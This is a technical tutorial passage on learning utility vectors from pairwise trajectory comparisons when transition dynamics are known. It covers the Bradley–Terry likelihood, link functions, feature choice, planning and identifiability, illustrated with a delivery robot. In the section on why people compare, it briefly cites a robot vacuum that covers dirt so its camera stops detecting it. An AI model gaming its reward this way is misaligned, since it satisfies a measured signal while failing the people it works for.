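# Learning utilities from trajectory comparisons when the transition dynamics are known

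## What does the learner know, and what must it find out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from feedback on its actions. Usually the feedback is a number, called the reward, that the program receives after every action, and the program tries to maximise the total. In preference-based reinforcement learning, instead of receiving rewards, the program shows a person two stretches of behaviour and asks which is better. It infers what it should aim for from a series of these answers.

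The learner is a program that may not know what its actions will lead to or what the person wants. If it starts with a correct model of how the world responds to it, it only has to learn what the person wants well enough to plan its actions.

### A decision process with the reward taken out

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the learner can be in), a set of actions, a probability for each possible starting state, and a horizon H, the number of steps in one episode. It also has transition dynamics, which give the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′ after the learner takes action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Finally, the usual model has a reward for each state and action. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning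 Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), building on a construction by Abbeel and Ng (2004), replaces this reward with a person who compares trajectories and sometimes makes mistakes.

A trajectory τ is the record of one episode: s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to step H. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may also take account of the step number, since an action that pays off later is pointless on the last step. A policy does not settle the trajectory by itself. The chance of seeing a particular τ is

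Pr(τ | π) = ρ(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

where ρ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The learner chooses the π factors; the others belong to the world. To know the dynamics is to have all the P factors before asking the first question. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, whose paper includes one of the main theoretical treatments of this case, assume that the learner knows ρ as well.

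### Why people compare

Wirth and colleagues list four problems with writing down a reward to tell a program what one wants. First, the program may collect the reward without doing the job, like a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up the dirt so that its camera no longer detects any. Second, the reward often has to guide the learner towards the goal as well as define it, and designers struggle to balance the two. Third, some outcomes seem to call for an infinite penalty, which standard algorithms can't handle. In a cancer-treatment benchmark where the simulated patient can die, the designer therefore has to pick an arbitrary finite penalty for death. Fourth, when several aims compete, somebody has to decide in advance how much each one counts relative to the others. With comparisons, the person doesn't have to name any of these figures, but the learner still ends up with a finite weight on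 the patient's death.

A person could instead score each episode. In *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Novoseller (2021) observes that people give unreliable scores, which can drift over time, and that they are often more accurate when choosing between two trials.

Demonstrations are the other alternative, but for some tasks nobody can provide them. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) considers swarms of robots, where a person knows what the swarm should achieve together but cannot translate this into a reward for each robot, and can hardly show a single robot what to do either. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) notes that an expert may recognise good behaviour in a complex robot without being able to produce it. A learner that has only the expert's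 trajectories also gets no feedback on new ones, so, as Wirth and colleagues note, it cannot improve on the demonstrations.

How well these claims hold for real people is a separate question. Wilson and colleagues tested their method with a programmed expert, which compared the learner's trajectories with those of a hand-designed target policy. Novoseller, by contrast, asked people wearing a robotic exoskeleton which walking gaits they preferred.

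A choice between two options yields only a single bit of information, and people have limited patience for answering questions. Novoseller cites Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, who worked on computer graphics design and judged in 2008 that asking a user more than 50 questions would be unacceptable in a real application.

The person could compare single actions, single states or whole trajectories. Wirth and colleagues regard trajectories as the least demanding for the person. A trajectory shows the outcome, whereas to compare two actions in a given state, the person has to foresee where each will lead. But the learner then has to work out which steps led to the preference (the temporal credit assignment problem). It helps if both trajectories begin in the same state. Otherwise the person may have preferred one trajectory for its better starting state, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm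 that could handle that.

### Visit counts and the utility vector

To learn from comparisons, the learner needs a numerical description of each trajectory τ, called the trajectory feature vector φ(τ). The simplest choice is to count visits. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) use one feature for each state-action pair, equal to the number of times the trajectory visits that pair, so S states and A actions give S × A features. They assume that a trajectory's value to the person is the sum of the values of its steps. If the utility vector w holds the value of one visit to each pair, the trajectory is worth w·φ(τ), the sum of each count times its weight.

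Counting visits requires first dividing the world into states. Akrour and colleagues let the robot do this itself. As it moves, it groups its sensor and motor readings into clusters, and it describes a trajectory by the share of time spent in each cluster. If the robot later discovers a new cluster, every earlier trajectory gets a zero for it, so old comparisons remain usable. For episodes of fixed length H, these shares are visit counts divided by H.

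A small example shows how the parts work together. A delivery robot takes three steps, the first always on road. It then chooses once between staying on the road and turning into a park where the ground is soft in places. Staying on the road always gives trajectory A, while turning into the park gives B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. The actions matter here only through the ground they lead to, so three counts are enough.

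| Trajectory | Steps | Counts (road, park, mud) | Utility under w = (0, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | road, road, road | (3, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B | road, park, park | (1, 2, 0) | 2 |
| C | road, park, mud | (1, 1, 1) | −1 |

The true w is (0, 1, −2). The person is indifferent to steps on the road, values each step in the park at 1, and dislikes a step in mud twice as much as they like a step in the park. The learner sees the first three columns but not the last. It can ask the person to choose between A and B, or between A and C. The person will tend to pick B over A and A over C, and will do so more reliably when the gap in utility is wider.

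### From trajectories to policies

The person judges trajectories, but the learner has to choose a policy, and the park policy produces sometimes B and sometimes C. The dynamics supply the link. The expected feature vector φ(π) is the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories that π produces, each weighted by its probability. Because utility is linear in the features, the average utility of a policy is the utility of its average features:

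E[w·φ(τ)] = w·E[φ(τ)] = w·φ(π)

For the park policy, the expected counts are 0.8 × (1, 2, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 1, 1) = (1, 1.8, 0.2). No trajectory has these counts, and the person never sees them. The park policy's expected utility is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. The road policy always produces A and has utility 0, so the robot should choose the park policy.

Now suppose it has rained, and the probability of ending in mud rises to 0.8. The expected counts of the park policy become (1, 1.2, 0.8) and its utility falls to 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so the road is now better. With mud probability p the park is worth 2 − 3p, so the switch comes at p = 2/3. The person's wishes haven't changed, and they would answer every comparison between A, B and C just as they did when it was dry. A learner that had inferred w could therefore switch to the road without asking anything, but one that had only recorded "this person likes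 the park policy" would have to start again.

The same separation protects against a misleading sample. If the robot tried the park once and happened to get C, the person would probably prefer A, and a naive learner might conclude that going to the park was a mistake. A learner that knows the dynamics can treat the answer as evidence about the utility of mud and still work out that mud is the less likely outcome on a dry day.

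For larger problems, the learner starts from ρ, uses π and P to push the probabilities forward one step at a time, and adds up the expected visits instead of listing every trajectory. In the dry park this gives (1, 0, 0) at the first step, (0, 1, 0) at the second and (0, 0.8, 0.2) at the third, which sum to the same expected counts as before. Pacchiano and colleagues identify the gain from a known model as the ability to compute a policy's expected features directly. They add that learning w from relative judgements remains difficult.

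### Planning once the utilities are in hand

The learner also has to find the best policy for a given w, and comparing all of them quickly becomes hopeless. With S states, A actions and H steps there are A^(S×H) deterministic policies, which for three states, two actions and four steps is already 4,096. Value iteration, the method that Novoseller sets out, avoids the list by working backwards from the end of the episode. Let Vₜ(s) be the most utility the learner can expect from step t onwards if it is then in state s. After the last step there is nothing left to gain, so V at step H + 1 is zero everywhere. For each earlier step,

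Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ w(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and w(s, a) is the entry of w for that state and action. The maximising action is the one the policy should take. For the 4,096 policies above, this means working out the bracket 24 times.

In the robot example the weights depend only on the ground. At the third step the values are 0 on road, 1 in the park and −2 in mud. One step earlier, being on the road is worth 0 + 0 = 0, and being in the park is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.4. At the first step the robot is on the road, and it turns off because 1.4 is greater than 0. If the probability of mud is 0.8 instead of 0.2, being in the park at the second step is worth −0.4, so the robot stays on the road.

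This procedure requires no new comparisons or trials in the world. Novoseller and colleagues note that when the dynamics and utilities are known, finding the optimal policy by dynamic programming is straightforward. The learner can also run the procedure on utility vectors it only suspects are right, to see which policy would be optimal under each.

However, the backward calculation requires utility to be a sum over steps, and Pacchiano and colleagues allow features that do not break up in this way. For example (the illustration is not theirs), a feature could record whether the robot had touched mud at any point in the episode. Once it had, touching more mud would not change the feature, so the best action would depend on the past as well as the present state. In their general setting the learner therefore has to consider policies that depend on the whole history so far, and there are vastly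 more of those. Continuous movement is another difficulty. According to Wirth and colleagues, several methods for robot arms search for a path with randomly grown trees. This kind of search finds a feasible path, but not necessarily the best one.

### What counts as known dynamics

Knowledge of the dynamics can come in several forms. The rules of a board game determine exactly which position follows from a move, although the learner still needs some model of the opponent. A physical model of a robot arm predicts where the arm will go. A simulator may provide less information than either. The one that Wilson and colleagues assume takes a starting state, a policy and a length, and returns one sampled trajectory but not the probabilities. The learner then has to estimate expected features by averaging over many runs, which takes computing time but none of the person's attention.

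In household robotics, one might know the dynamics but not the utilities. Wirth and colleagues describe simulated tasks by Jain and colleagues in which a robot arm carries a glass of water past a laptop, or a knife past a person. The planner can compute every path the arm might take, but geometry alone does not determine how far the arm should stay from the laptop, or how much delay is acceptable to keep that distance.

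The assumption that the dynamics are known is common. Six of the eleven entries in Wirth and colleagues' survey table of utility-learning methods require a known transition model. The assumption is also strong, since Wirth and colleagues warn that the dynamics of real-world problems are usually unknown and that a planner may exploit small errors in a model. When a human body is part of the system, as with an exoskeleton, an accurate simulation may not be feasible.

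### Where the setting comes from

Several of the methods from 2010 to 2012 that Wirth and colleagues survey needed a transition model, while others aimed to do without one. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) uses no simulator. In each round, the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against others, and the robot estimates from the rankings how good a policy is and uses that estimate to build new candidates. The paper reported trials with a single robot in a maze and with two interacting robots. The APRIL paper of 2012 added a way of choosing which policy to show next, and a couple of dozen rankings were then enough for a competent policy on two standard test problems. Wilson and colleagues did assume a simulator. To make the expert's task shorter, they asked for comparisons between pairs of brief runs from the same state, ten steps long in most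 of their experiments. A third approach began with *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), a first step towards combining reinforcement learning with preference learning. It ranked actions within a state and, as Wilson and colleagues point out, still relied on a known reward function.

In 2017, Wirth and colleagues sorted the field by what the learner tries to learn. Some methods, such as Wilson and colleagues', learn a policy directly. Others learn to predict which of two actions is preferable in each state. The rest estimate a utility function and then derive a policy from it. Each approach has drawbacks. Wilson and colleagues' method needs a meaningful measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define in many domains. Another method, which ranks policies against each other, needs new comparisons for every new pair of policies. A utility function can evaluate trajectories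 that the person has never seen, but errors in the estimate carry over into the policy, and if the function is linear, someone usually has to choose the features beforehand.

Knowing the dynamics strengthens the case for learning utilities. A learned policy, or a learned ranking of actions by their long-term results, depends on the dynamics and goes out of date when they change. Wirth and colleagues note that utilities attached to single steps don't depend on the dynamics, which often makes them simpler to learn, and that they are easier to transfer to another domain. Later theoretical work has mostly taken this approach. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) identify the 2019 paper by Novoseller and colleagues as the first with solid guarantees on regret, the utility lost by not having followed the best policy from the start. The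 algorithm in that paper learns the dynamics and the utilities together. Pacchiano and colleagues treat known and unknown dynamics separately, starting with the known case, where the learner only has to find w.

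## How do trajectory features enter the likelihood of a preference?

To find w, the learner must score every candidate utility vector by its likelihood, the probability that a person with those utilities would have given exactly the answers collected. For each comparison, it calculates each trajectory's value under the candidate vector and converts the difference into a probability. It then multiplies these probabilities across all comparisons.

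### From two trajectories to one probability

Suppose the person has to choose between τ1 and τ2, which are worth w·φ(τ1) and w·φ(τ2) to them. The Bradley–Terry model gives each trajectory a strength, the exponential of its utility. The chance that the person prefers τ1 is its share of the total strength:

Pr(y = 1 | τ1, τ2, w) = e^(w·φ(τ1)) / (e^(w·φ(τ1)) + e^(w·φ(τ2)))

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives

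Pr(y = 1 | τ1, τ2, w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)) = σ(w·x)

where x = φ(τ1) − φ(τ2) is the difference vector and σ is the logistic function. The trajectories now appear only through x. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, therefore treat the difference vector as a full description of the question. If two pairs of trajectories have the same x, the model treats them as the same question, however different they look on a screen.

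For the delivery robot with w = (0, 1, −2), the three possible comparisons come out as follows.

| Comparison | x (road, park, mud) | w·x | Probability of preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | (−2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.881 |
| C against A | (−2, 1, 1) | −1 | 0.269 |
| B against C | (0, 1, −1) | 3 | 0.953 |

The odds of preferring τ1 are e^(w·x) to 1, so each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Utility gaps add, so B is 3 above C because B is 2 above A and A is 1 above C. The probability of preferring B to C is 0.953, which is higher than the probability for either smaller gap (0.881 for B over A and 0.731 for A over C). Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this property strong stochastic transitivity.

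The classical Bradley–Terry model has no features. As *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) describes it, each item has its own score, and x contains a 1 for the first item, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. If every trajectory were treated as an item, the answers about A, B and C would have no bearing on a fourth trajectory, such as road, mud, mud. With visit counts as features, the learner can value that trajectory at −4 and predict that the person would choose A over it with probability 0.982, without having shown it to them.

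For a whole set of comparisons, the model assumes that the answers are independent once w and the trajectories are fixed. Someone who tries to stay consistent with their earlier answers would violate this. Under the assumption, the probabilities multiply:

L(w) = Π σ(w·xᵢ)^yᵢ × (1 − σ(w·xᵢ))^(1 − yᵢ)

The exponents select the right factor. When yᵢ is 1 the second factor becomes 1 and drops out, and when yᵢ is 0 the first does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

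ℓ(w) = Σ [ yᵢ log σ(wᵀxᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(wᵀxᵢ)) ]

Suppose the person prefers B to A, A to C and B to C. Under the true w, the likelihood of these answers is 0.881 × 0.731 × 0.953 = 0.613. Someone who liked mud as much as the park, with w = (0, 1, 1), would give them with probability 0.881 × 0.119 × 0.5 = 0.052, and someone with no preferences, answering by coin toss, would give them with probability 0.125. The true w therefore has the highest likelihood of the three. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), choosing the utilities that maximise this likelihood is the prevalent approach to learning from pairwise comparisons. Machine-learning papers often call this minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-likelihood, −ℓ(w).

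### The link function is a theory of mistakes

The logistic function is one of several possible link functions, which map utility differences to probabilities. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows any increasing link function. Novoseller and colleagues also require symmetry, so that swapping the two trajectories changes a probability p to 1 − p.

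If the person perceives the utility difference w·x with random error, and prefers τ1 when w·x plus the error is positive, then the distribution of the error determines the link. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) uses this idea to treat two standard models as cases of one, with logistic errors giving the Bradley–Terry model and Gaussian errors giving the Thurstone–Mosteller model. An error distributed uniformly over an interval gives the linear link, and no error gives the noiseless link.

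With the noiseless link, the person always chooses the trajectory with the higher utility. Each answer then restricts w to one side of a plane through the origin, the side where w·x is positive if the person preferred τ1. Every candidate w has likelihood 1 or 0, so one mistaken answer can rule out the true w. If the person prefers B to A and A to C but then mistakenly picks C over B, no utility vector fits, because B would need both higher and lower utility than C. Under the logistic link, the same three answers have probability 0.031 at the true w, so the learner becomes less certain but can keep updating.

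The logistic link usually has a temperature c, which sets how noisy the answers are:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(w·x / c)

The answers become noiseless as c approaches zero and get closer to coin tosses as c grows. Some papers use the inverse temperature β = 1/c instead. Dividing every weight by c has the same effect as dividing w·x by c, so Novoseller and colleagues absorb the constant into the utilities in their theoretical analysis.

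The linear link is

Pr(y = 1) = 1/2 + w·x / c

This makes the average answer a linear function of w, so the learner can use ordinary linear regression. However, the formula gives a valid probability only if w·x lies between −c/2 and c/2. With c = 4, the chance of preferring B to C would be 1.25. In their simulations, Novoseller and colleagues avoid this by setting c to twice the episode length times the gap between the largest and smallest step utilities. For the robot, c is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18.

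| Comparison | Noiseless | Logistic, c = 1 | Logistic, c = 10 | Linear, c = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.881 | 0.550 | 0.611 |
| C over A | 0 | 0.269 | 0.475 | 0.444 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.953 | 0.574 | 0.667 |

With the safe value of c, the predicted probability of preferring either trajectory stays close to one half. This value also depends on the worst possible outcome, even if that outcome is not in the comparison. If a step in mud were worth −20 instead of −2, c would have to rise to 126 and the probability of preferring B to A would fall to 0.516, although neither trajectory contains any mud. The logistic link doesn't have this restriction because it flattens out as the gap widens. Which link best describes real people is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

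Whatever the link function, the noise is in the person's answers, not in their utility function. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* therefore judges a learner by how well it predicts which option has the higher true utility, which is what a planner needs, rather than which option the person will choose on a given occasion.

### How one answer reaches several weights

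The gradient of ℓ(w) points in the direction in which the log-likelihood rises fastest. It shows how the logistic model handles temporal credit assignment, turning one bit about a whole trajectory into information about road, park and mud.

Write z for w·x. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and that of log(1 − σ(z)) is −σ(z). Since z changes with w at the rate x, each comparison contributes (1 − σ(w·x))x if the person preferred τ1 and −σ(w·x)x if they preferred τ2. One formula covers both cases:

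∇ℓ(w) = Σ (yᵢ − σ(w·xᵢ)) xᵢ

The number in brackets is the gap between the answer and the prediction. Multiplying it by the vector xᵢ gives each feature a value in proportion to how much the two trajectories differ on that feature, so a feature on which they agree gets zero.

Suppose the robot starts with w = (0, 0, 0), so that every prediction is 0.5, and gets the same three answers as before:

- B over A contributes 0.5 × (−2, 2, 0) = (−1, 1, 0). The weight on park should go up and the weight on road down. Neither trajectory has any mud in it, so there is no change there.
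- A over C contributes −0.5 × (−2, 1, 1) = (1, −0.5, −0.5). Park and mud get equal blame, because C has one more step of each than A does.
- B over C contributes 0.5 × (0, 1, −1) = (0, 0.5, −0.5). These trajectories differ only in their last step, so the answer bears directly on park against mud.

The sum is (0, 1, −1). The second answer wrongly counted against the park, but the other two outweigh it. Although nobody told the robot which step the person objected to, it can work this out because the same features occur in different combinations across trajectories.

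Surprising answers have more influence on the gradient. At the true w, the predicted probability that B is preferred to A is 0.881, so the gap between the answer and the prediction is 0.119 if the answer is B and −0.881 if it is A. If x = 0, the prediction is 0.5 for every w and the gradient is zero, so the learner gains nothing from asking.

Following the gradient uphill is safe in this model because ℓ(w) is concave: it has no lower peak on which the learner could get stuck. To see this, differentiate again. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so with pᵢ = σ(w·xᵢ) the matrix of second derivatives is

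∇²ℓ(w) = −Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

The curvature of the log-likelihood in any direction v is −Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·xᵢ)². Every term in the sum is a square times a positive number, so the curvature is never positive. If v·xᵢ = 0 for every comparison, the curvature is zero and the log-likelihood is flat in that direction. This happens here with v = (1, 1, 1), since all the robot's trajectories have three steps. To estimate w, Pacchiano and colleagues subtract a penalty on large weights, which makes the function strictly concave.

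The proof relies on w·x being linear in w. If a neural network computes the utilities, the log-likelihood is still concave in the utility differences, but generally not in the network's parameters.

### Why the transition probabilities cancel

So far the dynamics have not appeared in the likelihood at all, although they helped to determine which trajectories the person saw. To check that leaving them out is legitimate, write down the probability of everything that happens in one round. The learner picks policies π1 and π2 on the basis of the history so far, the world produces a trajectory from each, and the person answers:

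Pr(round | history, w) = Pr(π1, π2 | history) × Pr(τ1 | π1) × Pr(τ2 | π2) × σ(w·x)^y × (1 − σ(w·x))^(1 − y)

The two trajectory terms contain the starting probabilities ρ, the policies' action probabilities and all the transition probabilities P. None of them depends on w. The choice of policies may depend on the person's earlier answers, but those are already in the history, so it doesn't depend on the unknown w in any other way. Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives

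log Pr(all rounds | w) = ℓ(w) + a term that does not contain w

The extra term shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, so it changes neither their ranking nor the differences between their scores. Once the trajectories are given, the dynamics do not affect the likelihood of w.

In the comparison of A with C, the person prefers A. The park policy produces C with probability 0.2 on a dry day and 0.8 after rain. Under the true w, the probability of seeing C and getting this answer is therefore 0.2 × 0.731 = 0.146 on a dry day and 0.8 × 0.731 = 0.585 after rain. For someone who likes mud, with w = (0, 1, 1), the probabilities are 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.024 and 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095. In either weather, the answer multiplies the odds of the true w against this alternative by about 6.1.

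The algorithm that Zhan and colleagues propose for known dynamics fits the rewards to the preferences without the transition model, which it uses only to search for a policy. When the dynamics are unknown, Zhan and colleagues estimate them separately from the rewards. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates the dynamics from recorded behaviour and the rewards from preferences. A Bayesian learner can also estimate the two separately if its prior beliefs about w and the dynamics are independent.

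Not every method of learning what people want has this separation. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, the probability of a demonstrated action depends on how much reward the demonstrator can expect to collect after taking it, which depends on the dynamics. Such a demonstrator, with the true w and inverse temperature 1, would turn the delivery robot into the park with probability σ(1.4) = 0.802 on a dry day and σ(−0.4) = 0.401 after rain, so the learner has to know about the weather to interpret the turn.

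*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) points out that a learner using demonstrations has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, which can take hours or days for complex visual tasks. With comparisons, it only has to add up the rewards along trajectories it already has. The paper's method first learns a small set of features for Atari games, then draws 100,000 candidate reward functions from the Bayesian posterior in five minutes on a laptop.

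The dynamics cancel only if the person judges just the trajectories they have seen. If they also considered what might have happened, or what would probably happen next, their answers would depend on the dynamics; a later section covers such models. The learner also has to keep the trajectories. If it recorded only that the park policy had beaten the road policy, it would have to average over the trajectories the person might have seen, weighted by transition probabilities.

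### Comparing policies is a different question

That average raises the question of what it means to prefer one policy to another. Pacchiano and colleagues define it by putting expected feature vectors into the same formula:

Pr(π1 preferred to π2) = σ(w·(φ(π1) − φ(π2)))

On a dry day the park policy has an expected utility of 1.4 and the road policy 0, so the formula gives σ(1.4) = 0.802. But suppose the robot runs each policy once and asks the person which trajectory was better. It gets B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2, and the park wins with probability

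0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.758

The two numbers differ because the logistic function is curved, so the average of its values is not its value at the average. In their setting, the person still compares sampled trajectories. The formula for policies gives another definition of regret, and they show that the policy with the highest expected utility is also the best by this measure.

When the person has judged particular trajectories, the learner therefore has to use the features of those trajectories in the likelihood rather than expected features. If it used the expected difference (−2, 1.8, 0.2) for every comparison of park with road, it would end up fitting σ(w·x) to 0.758, the rate at which the person prefers park. It would then estimate that the park policy is better by 1.14 instead of 1.4, and more data would not correct the error.

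The policy that wins most comparisons is sometimes not the one with the highest average reward. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but with noiseless comparisons it wins only one time in ten. The paper also proves that policies can beat each other in a cycle. For example (these numbers are not from the paper), suppose that policy X always earns 3, Y earns 5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 1, and Z earns 4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 64% of the time and Z beats X 60% of the time. A learner that only counted wins would find no best policy here, though X has the highest average.

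The logistic link reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the example from Xu and colleagues, with a temperature of 1, the better policy wins with probability 0.521, because the logistic function is nearly linear over such small gaps. If every utility were 100 times larger, it would win with probability 0.342. With a linear link, the better policy cannot lose more often than it wins, because the average of a linear function is its value at the average. For the robot with c = 18, both calculations give 0.578. Xu and colleagues therefore list the linear link among the cases in which preferences between policies agree with expected utility.

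A learner that has inferred w avoids the problem, because it can compare expected utilities instead of counting wins.

### What the features leave out

The likelihood can use any trajectory features, but the choice of features determines which preferences w can express. Additive features are sums over steps, φ(τ) = Σ φ(sₜ, aₜ), and ignore the order of the steps. Visit counts are the simplest case. A robot that goes road, mud, park has the same counts as one that goes road, park, mud, so the feature difference x is 0 and the model gives each trajectory a probability of 1/2 of being preferred. No w based on these counts can represent a person's hatred of the robot arriving dirty.

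Discounted features are also additive, but they give later steps less weight. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use φ(τ) = Σ γᵗφ(sₜ, aₜ), where t starts at 0 and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the robot's three steps have weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81. B is then worth 1.71 instead of 2 and C −0.72 instead of −1, so the chance of preferring B to A falls from 0.881 to 0.847. The order of the steps now matters a little. Road, mud, park is worth −0.99, so the person should prefer C, which has the mud last, with probability 0.567, although someone worried about arriving dirty would want the opposite. Discounting also allows for episodes that never end. Nobody can watch an infinite trajectory, but the learner can cut it off where the remaining steps hardly affect its value.

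Other features are not sums over steps. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes a simulated robot that tosses an object towards baskets. One feature, the total of the angular displacements at each step, is additive. Another, the object's greatest height, is not additive, because a step increases it only by going above every previous step. A third is the final distance to the nearest basket, which a planner can treat as a reward on the last step. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) note in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, that because people compare whole trajectories, designers can define features of the whole trajectory directly.

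A feature can describe the whole trajectory, such as whether the robot touched mud at any point, without changing the form of the likelihood. The learner still computes the feature difference x and σ(w·x), the log-likelihood is still concave in the weights w, and the dynamics still cancel. However, credit assignment becomes coarser, because the gradient can change the weight on the mud feature but can't attribute the preference to one of several muddy steps.

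Such a feature also makes the best action depend on the past, so a planner that ignores the past loses utility. Suppose the person subtracts 3 units of utility once if the robot touches mud, however often it does so, and 1 unit if it takes a detour. The robot reaches a junction where it can take a muddy short cut or a clean detour. If it has not yet touched mud, it should take the detour, which loses 1 unit instead of 3. If it has already touched mud, it should take the short cut, which loses nothing more. The best action differs even though the junction and everything that can happen after it are the same in both cases.

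Suppose the robot arrives muddy half the time. If it chooses according to its past, it gets −1 when clean and −3 when muddy, an average of −2. Always taking the detour gives −1 when clean and −4 when muddy, an average of −2.5, and always taking the short cut gives −3. No rule based only on the present location, even a randomised one, can do better than −2.5. Zhan and colleagues, like Pacchiano and colleagues, therefore allow history-dependent policies. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) also defines policies as maps from sequences of states to actions.

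In this example, it is enough to add one piece of memory to the state, which records whether the robot is clean or muddy. The penalty of 3 then applies to the step where the robot changes from clean to muddy, so utility is again a sum over steps, and value iteration works on twice as many states. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) applies this idea to tasks where the reward depends on the order in which an agent completes its subtasks, and represents the memory as a finite-state machine. For the greatest height, the memory would have to hold the highest point so far, which can take many values. If a feature depends on every detail of the past, the memory may have to hold the entire history.

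How the person watching values a step may depend on what they saw earlier. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) models this with a hidden state that builds up as the person watches the trajectory in order and alters how they value each step. The hidden state could represent a preference for seeing tasks done in a certain order, or a mood that earlier events have spoiled. The learner can then no longer calculate φ(τ) in advance and fit w, because it also has to learn how the hidden state changes. The concavity result above no longer applies in general.

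## Which utilities can comparisons tell apart?

Different utility vectors can imply the same probabilities for every answer the person could give. More questions cannot distinguish these vectors, so the learner's choice among them depends on its prior. Whether confusing them harms planning depends on which vectors they are and whether the dynamics stay the same.

### Directions that no comparison tests

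The likelihood depends on w only through w·x, so w and w + v predict the same answers if v·x = 0 for every comparison.

Suppose the person follows the logistic link with a known temperature of 1 and the learner repeats each question without limit. For a question with difference vector x, the share of answers in favour of the first trajectory converges to σ(w·x), and the learner can recover w·x because σ is strictly increasing. Since w·x is linear in x, these values determine the component of w in the span of the difference vectors, but give no information about the component orthogonal to that span. The number of dimensions the learner can recover is therefore the rank of the matrix whose rows are the difference vectors.

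A learner that knows the dynamics can compute this rank before requesting any comparisons, because it can list the possible trajectories and take the differences between their features.

### Adding a constant to every utility

When trajectories are represented by visit counts and the horizon is fixed at H, the counts of every trajectory sum to H, so the entries of every count difference x sum to zero. Adding a constant k to all the utilities raises the value of every trajectory by kH, which cancels in any comparison.

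The delivery robot's three difference vectors are (−2, 2, 0), (−2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1). The third is the first minus the second, so the rank is two, and the robot can learn only two independent differences between its three utilities. If the person prefers B to A 88.1% of the time, the log-odds are 2. B has two park steps where A has two road steps, so a park step is worth 1 more than a road step. Similarly, if the person prefers B to C 95.3% of the time, a mud step is worth 3 less than a park step. The utilities (0, 1, −2) and (5, 6, 3) both fit these preferences. Adding a constant k to every utility adds kH to the expected utility of every policy, so the robot can use either.

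This changes when episodes vary in length. Suppose the robot can switch itself off after the first step, which gives a trajectory D with counts (1, 0, 0). Comparing B with D gives x = (0, 2, 0), and the answers show that a park step is worth 1 more than a step spent switched off, which has utility zero in the model. Adding a constant k to all three utilities can now change the plan too. On a dry day, it changes the value of the park policy from 1.4 to 1.4 + 3k and the value of switching off from 0 to k, so the robot would switch itself off for any k below −0.7.

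Novoseller and colleagues include a task of this kind in their simulations. A car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. Each step has a utility of −1, and the episode ends when the car reaches the hilltop or after 500 steps. If a learner added 1 to every utility, all trajectories would have a total utility of zero, so reaching the hilltop would be no better than staying in the valley.

### Scale, and why mistakes are informative

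Doubling both w and the temperature c changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the scale of w. The scale does not affect planning, since the best policy for w is also the best for 2w. It matters only if the learner has to weigh these utilities against something in other units, such as the time or money needed to ask another question.

With the noiseless link, comparisons leave much more than the scale of w undetermined. Repeating a question adds nothing, because the answer never varies. If w fits all the answers, so does every positive multiple of w, so the vectors that fit form a cone with its tip at the origin. This cone is wide in the robot example. Let the utilities of road, park and mud be 0, 1 and m. The person prefers B to A, A to C and B to C, which covers every pair. Preferring A to C requires 1 + m to be negative, so m can be anything below −1. On a dry day the park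 policy is worth 1.8 + 0.2m, which is 1.4 if m is −2 but −2.2 if m is −20, so even the answers to every possible question don't determine whether the robot should turn into the park.

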